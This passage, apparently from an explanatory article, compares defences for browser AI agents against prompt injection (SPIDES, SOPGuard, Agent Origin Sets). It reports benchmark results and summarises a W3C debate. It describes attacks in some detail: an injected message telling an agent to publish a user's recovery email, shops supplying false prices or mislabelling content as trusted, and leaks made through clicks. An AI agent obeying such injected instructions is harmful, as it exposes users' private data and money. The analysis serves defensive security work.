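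If the user trusts both shops, the agent can read the prices and send the email without asking the user, and an instruction hidden in a correctly labelled review never reaches the main model. If lights.example is untrusted, SPIDES hides its price. Once the agent reveals the price to make the comparison, it has to ask the user before opening mail.example and again before pressing "Send", so the order of the steps affects how often the user has to answer.

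SPIDES still permits some leaks between trusted sites. If `P_T` holds, the agent can send private data to any destination, because the design assumes that no attacker influenced the decision. An agent trying to be helpful could enter the sister's address in shop.example's "share this product" form, and SPIDES would not ask the user. A dishonest shop on the trusted list could also label its own request for the address as trusted.

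### What the labels block, and what they cost

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a set of 28 artificial websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. To simulate a worst-case attacker, they replaced the main model's response with the actions the attacker wanted whenever a malicious instruction reached the model. The test therefore measured whether the defence could contain a fully compromised model.

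SPIDES stopped every attack. The table compares it with SOPGuard and an undefended agent, using overall rates calculated from the published results for each type of task and attack.

| Model | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: SOPGuard | Tasks completed: SPIDES | Attacks succeeding: no defence | Attacks succeeding: SOPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 93.2% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 57.9% |
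| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 85.7% | 77.2% | 95.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 58.2% | 67.1% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.2% | 92.5% | 73.2% |

SPIDES lowered the task completion rates of three of the models by 5 to 11 percentage points. Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with it, because its provider's safety filters had blocked some tasks involving passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid some of that text from the main model. The estimated cost of a run rose from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

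SOPGuard did badly in this test partly because it isn't designed to stop attacks within one origin. In one scenario, a direct message on a social network contained instructions for the agent to copy the user's private recovery email into their public profile. SOPGuard never prompted the user, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES blocked it every time, because the agent couldn't save the profile once the agent's context had become untrusted. Agent Origin Sets would not separate the message from the profile either, since both are on one permitted site.

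MicroNet also has a task much like the lamp comparison, in which the agent checks a speaker's discount on a deals site against its regular price on a shopping search engine. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES asked for none in 21 of them. Across all tasks, however, SPIDES asked more often, averaging 1.84 approvals per completed task compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

These results are for an ideal user who can always tell a safe request from an unsafe one. Real users are far less reliable, as Anthropic found when it tested permission prompts. The researchers also labelled MicroNet's pages themselves, but on the real web thousands of operators would have to label theirs correctly. An analytics script that can change shop.example's page could also change its labels.

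*Prismata* (2026) relies less on operators because it labels a page's elements itself, usually without exposing the step that decides the labels to text an attacker controls. That step may still be exposed to injected text if the text lies on the path to the element the agent needs and nothing in the page's structure marks it as someone else's content.

An agent can also reveal private information without copying any text. Suppose it reads in an email that the sister can spend only £50, then sets shop.example's price filter to £50. The shop learns the budget from the agent's choice. *AgentTell* (2026) studied such leaks in 9,760 sessions with six models. SOPGuard checks only the text an agent writes, so it would miss a choice made by clicking. SPIDES applies the context's label to clicks too, but still allows them when `P_T` holds.

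Neither system resolves how to handle website tools. SPIDES treats a browser action according to its target because nobody can know in advance everything a click will do. A WebMCP tool's description doesn't prove what the tool does, so a browser would probably have to treat every call to a tool on a trusted site as consequential, even a call to `order_status`. The `exposedTo` list doesn't help because it controls which pages can call a tool, not what information an agent brings to the call.

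### The W3C session of November 2025

A month before Google described Agent Origin Sets, a W3C session chaired by Chris Fredrickson and Johann Hofmann debated whether browsers should limit agents in this way. The minutes, W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), list some participants only by chat name.

One of them, "aaj", argued that defenders would probably never beat attackers by training models. Aaj proposed a fixed "outer envelope", a set of sites where the agent could act for a given request, with further rules on where it could paste data or fill in passwords. Other defences would then have fewer attacks to handle. Huang wanted standards to treat the agent and the browser as separate, so that a predictable browser could enforce rules on an unpredictable agent. Another participant suggested that users grant access to a service such as Gmail at the start of a task,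 or of one part of it, while the agent stays logged out of everything else.

The main objection was that an agent can do harm without leaving the envelope. A participant, mt_hates_irc, gave the example of a shop that uses prompt injection to steer an agent towards a slightly overpriced product within the user's budget. People respond differently to marketing, but a trick that works on one agent could affect all of the millions of people who may use it. Aaj replied that this was less frightening than a shop reading the user's email. That is true of a single sale and is a good reason to have the envelope, but the envelope doesn't prevent the overcharging.

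Others doubted that sites would label their content honestly, which matters for a system such as SPIDES. A developer for publishers predicted that publishers who didn't want agents on their sites would mark all their content untrusted and all their ads trusted. Another participant imagined a shop that marks the real price "unsafe" and offers agents a "safe" button with a higher price. A third thought that labels steering agents away from sensitive content would still help, because attackers can find such content without the labels.

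Hiding content from agents also drew objections. A user might be frustrated if the agent couldn't see something on the screen. Mt_hates_irc warned that if agents and people see different things, nobody will be able to diagnose attacks on agents. Chrome's design accepts some of these drawbacks by hiding unrelated frames. The session ended without a decision.

### A false price inside the boundary

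Suppose shop.example's tool returns a price of £49 for the lamp, but the shop charges £59 at checkout. Agent Origin Sets would admit the shop because it is relevant to the task. A signed-out session would collect the same false price. SOPGuard would correctly record that the price came from shop.example, and SPIDES would label the price trusted if the user trusted the shop. In each case, if the agent finishes the task, the sister receives an email with the wrong price.

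Isolation can therefore stop the tool from obtaining the user's bank balance, but it doesn't reveal that the tool is lying. A tool can lie even if it can send the agent very little information. Zverev and colleagues tested an earlier defence, UCM, that hides untrusted text from the main model and passes on only restricted values, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. UCM stopped every injected instruction, but attackers who supplied false data for the agent to rely on succeeded in 43% to 63% of runs, depending on the model.

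SPIDES stopped those attacks too, by asking for approval before the agent acted on untrusted data. But the false data in the test came from ordinary users of a site, whose posts carried the "untrusted" label. A shop that lies about its own price would also choose the label for that price, and could mark it as trusted.

### Trust in the browser's maker

At the W3C session, Benjamin VanderSloot asked whether the proposals amounted to the user's software protecting the user from their own browser. VanderSloot thought this seemed silly and wanted the group to settle the threat model first. The question arises when one company makes both the browser and the agent. In Chrome, Google supplies the planning model, the critic that evaluates new sites and the browser that enforces the result. Under one setting in Chromium's code, the browser queries the agent's own client about whether the agent may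 visit a new site.

This arrangement can still protect users from dishonest websites, because Google has good reason to prevent thefts through Chrome. It protects them much less from Google's own mistakes or interests. For example, Google earns money from shopping advertisements, so it has a stake in which shops its gate classifies as relevant. Outsiders can check the order of the tests by reading Chromium's code, but they can't check a model's relevance classifications in the same way.

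Even with labels, SPIDES assumes that the browser, the agent's software, the model and the model's provider are all trustworthy. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, it receives whatever the model reads, including the emails in the user's inbox, even if no shop ever receives them. Brave promises not to log or keep users' data, but a user can't confirm that from the browser.

Employers have more control than individual users. According to Berschadski, companies can apply the same data-loss rules to Chrome's agent as to their staff, and Chrome's history marks the background pages the agent visited. An employer can also block the agent from lights.example before any of Google's other navigation checks run. Someone using Chrome at home can watch the agent's work log and stop the task, but has to rely on Google to decide which sites belong in the task.
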